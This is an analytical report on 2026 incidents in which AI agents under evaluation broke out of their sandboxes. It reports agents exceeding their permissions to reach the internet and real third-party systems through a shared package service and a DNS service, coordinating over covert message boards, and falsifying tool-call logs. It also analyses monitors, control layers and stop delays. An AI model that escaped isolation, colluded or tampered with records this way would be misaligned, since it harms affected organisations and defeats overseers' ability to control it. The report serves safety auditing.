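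**Control layer.** OpenAI had deliberately left out its production safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the agents ran without the production instructions, the automatic reviewer of actions or the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The reasoning monitors weren't running in these evaluations either. An auditor shouldn't count these checks as having missed anything, since they were never applied to the agents' actions.

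At the tool-access layer, many workloads shared one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. In June, agents exploited a flaw in the service to turn that credential into administrator access. The shared credential also made it easy for agents to leave messages for each other without exploiting any flaw.

The sandbox blocked direct internet connections, but the package service could reach the internet to download software. Agents used previously unknown flaws in the service to send their own requests through it. The service was therefore a common cause of two failures, because it connected the agents to the internet and to one another.

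The audit also has to consider whether the logs are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of a tool call in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples they found were small tests, though they might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are compatible only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received, or if OpenAI is describing other attempts. The operations company can avoid this uncertainty by having the database gate keep its own log on a machine the agent can't reach.

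The outside investigation wasn't fully independent of the agents it examined. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They spot-checked its work but couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

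### Warnings that reached people

Several warnings reached OpenAI's staff before the attack.

| Date | What staff found | What they did | Time before the first breach of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance didn't reach the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident | About six weeks |
| June 27 | An evaluation using the package service as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop | 14 days |
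| July 5 | An administrator-level takeover of the package service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it | 6 days |

Detection therefore worked at least partly, and the failures came afterwards. On June 27, a monitor raised an alarm and the responders traced it to the right evaluation, but they let the evaluation continue, a decision that a better detector would not have changed.

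The July 5 response was more serious but focused on the service. Staff removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the routes they knew about. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, so a test that repeated only the old methods might have passed. The cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet by another route just after midnight on July 8. The company would have needed to search for any route to the internet, including ones it had never seen, before restarting the evaluations.

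OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its shorter summary says they "should have".

These accounts may also be incomplete. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose an earlier incident in which a group of its agents took over a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. A company auditing itself can leave out an embarrassing earlier incident, so an outside auditor needs access to the original records. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and to test what happens when developers remove parts of that data.

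### Two estimates of what would have helped

Wijk and colleagues didn't check OpenAI's estimates of the 100-fold reduction from its production setup and of the alarm more than a day before the breach. The effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of their investigation.

The 100-fold figure comes from preliminary experiments. The technical report attributes it to ChatGPT's control layer in one passage and to Codex's in another. The baseline used the simpler instructions that OpenAI gives research models, and the report doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the control layer. OpenAI also says only that the tendency "can" drop this much, so a drop of this size may not be typical.

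Even a reliable 100-fold reduction might not have prevented the attack. Suppose one run in ten would have tried to compromise infrastructure, and the production setup reduced that to one in 1,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and 20,000 runs would still have included about 20 attempts. One success could have been enough, because agents shared their methods. Of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time the attack took off, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. The agents' decisions were far from independent, and testing each agent alone would not reveal this.

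The monitoring claim is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight, so a fairer test would finalize their design first and then use incidents that nobody had used in building them. The claim also needs a false-alarm rate, because reviewers would probably have missed this alert if the monitor had also flagged thousands of harmless runs a day.

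An alert more than a day early would have helped only if someone had stopped the runs. OpenAI's staff had two weeks after the June 27 alert to stop them and didn't.

### The changes and the September incident

OpenAI responded to most of these failures. It removed the package service from the research environment and began running high-risk code in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster of machines. It extended reasoning monitors to more workloads and introduced round-the-clock paging for severe alerts. It also began adding automated probes to test its controls and building tools to stop evaluations quickly.

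According to Fortune (2026), the monitors may take up to 30 minutes to issue an alert, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent making 20 calls a minute could complete 1,200 calls in that hour, even if both time limits are met.

The changes were tested on September 20, when an agent in a training run had to find information about the author of a blog post. The agent wasn't supposed to have internet access, and a web proxy blocked its direct request to a public chatbot. But it was able to send the chatbot questions through a service that translates website names into network addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its new measures on August 18.

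The results differed from one part of the response to another.

- **Isolation failed.** An allowed service again provided a route to the internet, although this time the agent used it only to question a chatbot.
- **Detection worked much better.** Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, compared with eight days in July, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) and OpenAI's timeline.
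- **Stopping failed.** The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports from OpenAI's account.

The failed automatic stop also interfered with the manual one because, according to OpenAI, it caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. An automatic and a manual stop can therefore fail together if people assume they needn't act when the automatic one hasn't triggered. At 20 calls a minute, two and a half hours would allow 3,000 calls, or 15% of the operations agent's monthly total. A regular drill that timed the stop from alert to last call might have revealed both problems.

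The incident also shows that training does not always prevent unwanted behaviour. OpenAI said the reward signal in this training run already correctly penalised what the agent did.

OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It added blocking at two independent layers and said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further. These measures may work, but no later incident had tested them by the time of these reports. We also can't tell from one detected escape how many others went undetected. Kahn mentions a claim by the research organisation Transluce that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI hadn't answered the claim.

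### Whether the test incidents had a common cause

OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. The review found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest was in April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the activity.

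All six runs involved environments from Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic test its models. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, although the instructions told Claude that it had none. Claude therefore mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. In the four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

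The three Anthropic incidents therefore had a common cause, so counting them as three independent failures of isolation would be misleading. OpenAI's July incident had a different cause, since the agents got out of OpenAI's own environment by exploiting flaws.

Isolation wasn't the problem in another case, which comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. The institute ran 122 tests with live internet access and the models' cyber classifiers turned off. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. In one, it used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. The institute suggests that unclear instructions may have contributed, because nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet.

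| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, from April | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | OpenAI's own | Irregular's | UK institute's |
| Internet access | Blocked, except through a shared service | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Relevant instruction | Use only the intended vulnerability | There is no internet access | No explicit rules for using the internet |
| Missing safeguards | Production safeguards and reasoning monitors | Production classifiers and monitoring | Cyber classifiers |

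Two actions in 122 runs are too few to estimate a useful rate. If they came from separate runs, the true share of runs with such an action could be from about 0.2% to 6% (at 95% confidence). The institute's tests are more useful for showing that closing every hole in a sandbox wouldn't have been enough. An agent with legitimate internet access also needs limits on which outside systems it may use, and a gate that enforces them.

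In all three cases, the testers had removed some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so protection depended more on isolation and instructions. No single evaluator or network setting explains all three. Anthropic says its production safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents, but like OpenAI's estimates, this is a developer's own judgement about checks that weren't running.

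It is unclear whether the same problem also caused the test incidents at Meta and Google. Anthropic names Irregular but doesn't say whether other developers used the same environment or settings. To settle this, each developer would have to publish the evaluator's name, the version of the environment and its network configuration at the time.

Anthropic's review is a good example for the operations company to follow. It began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the following day. A random 5% sample of the runs would have had only about a 26% chance of including any of the six. When another company reports a new kind of failure, the operations company should search all its logs for the same pattern, then add that failure to its planted actions.
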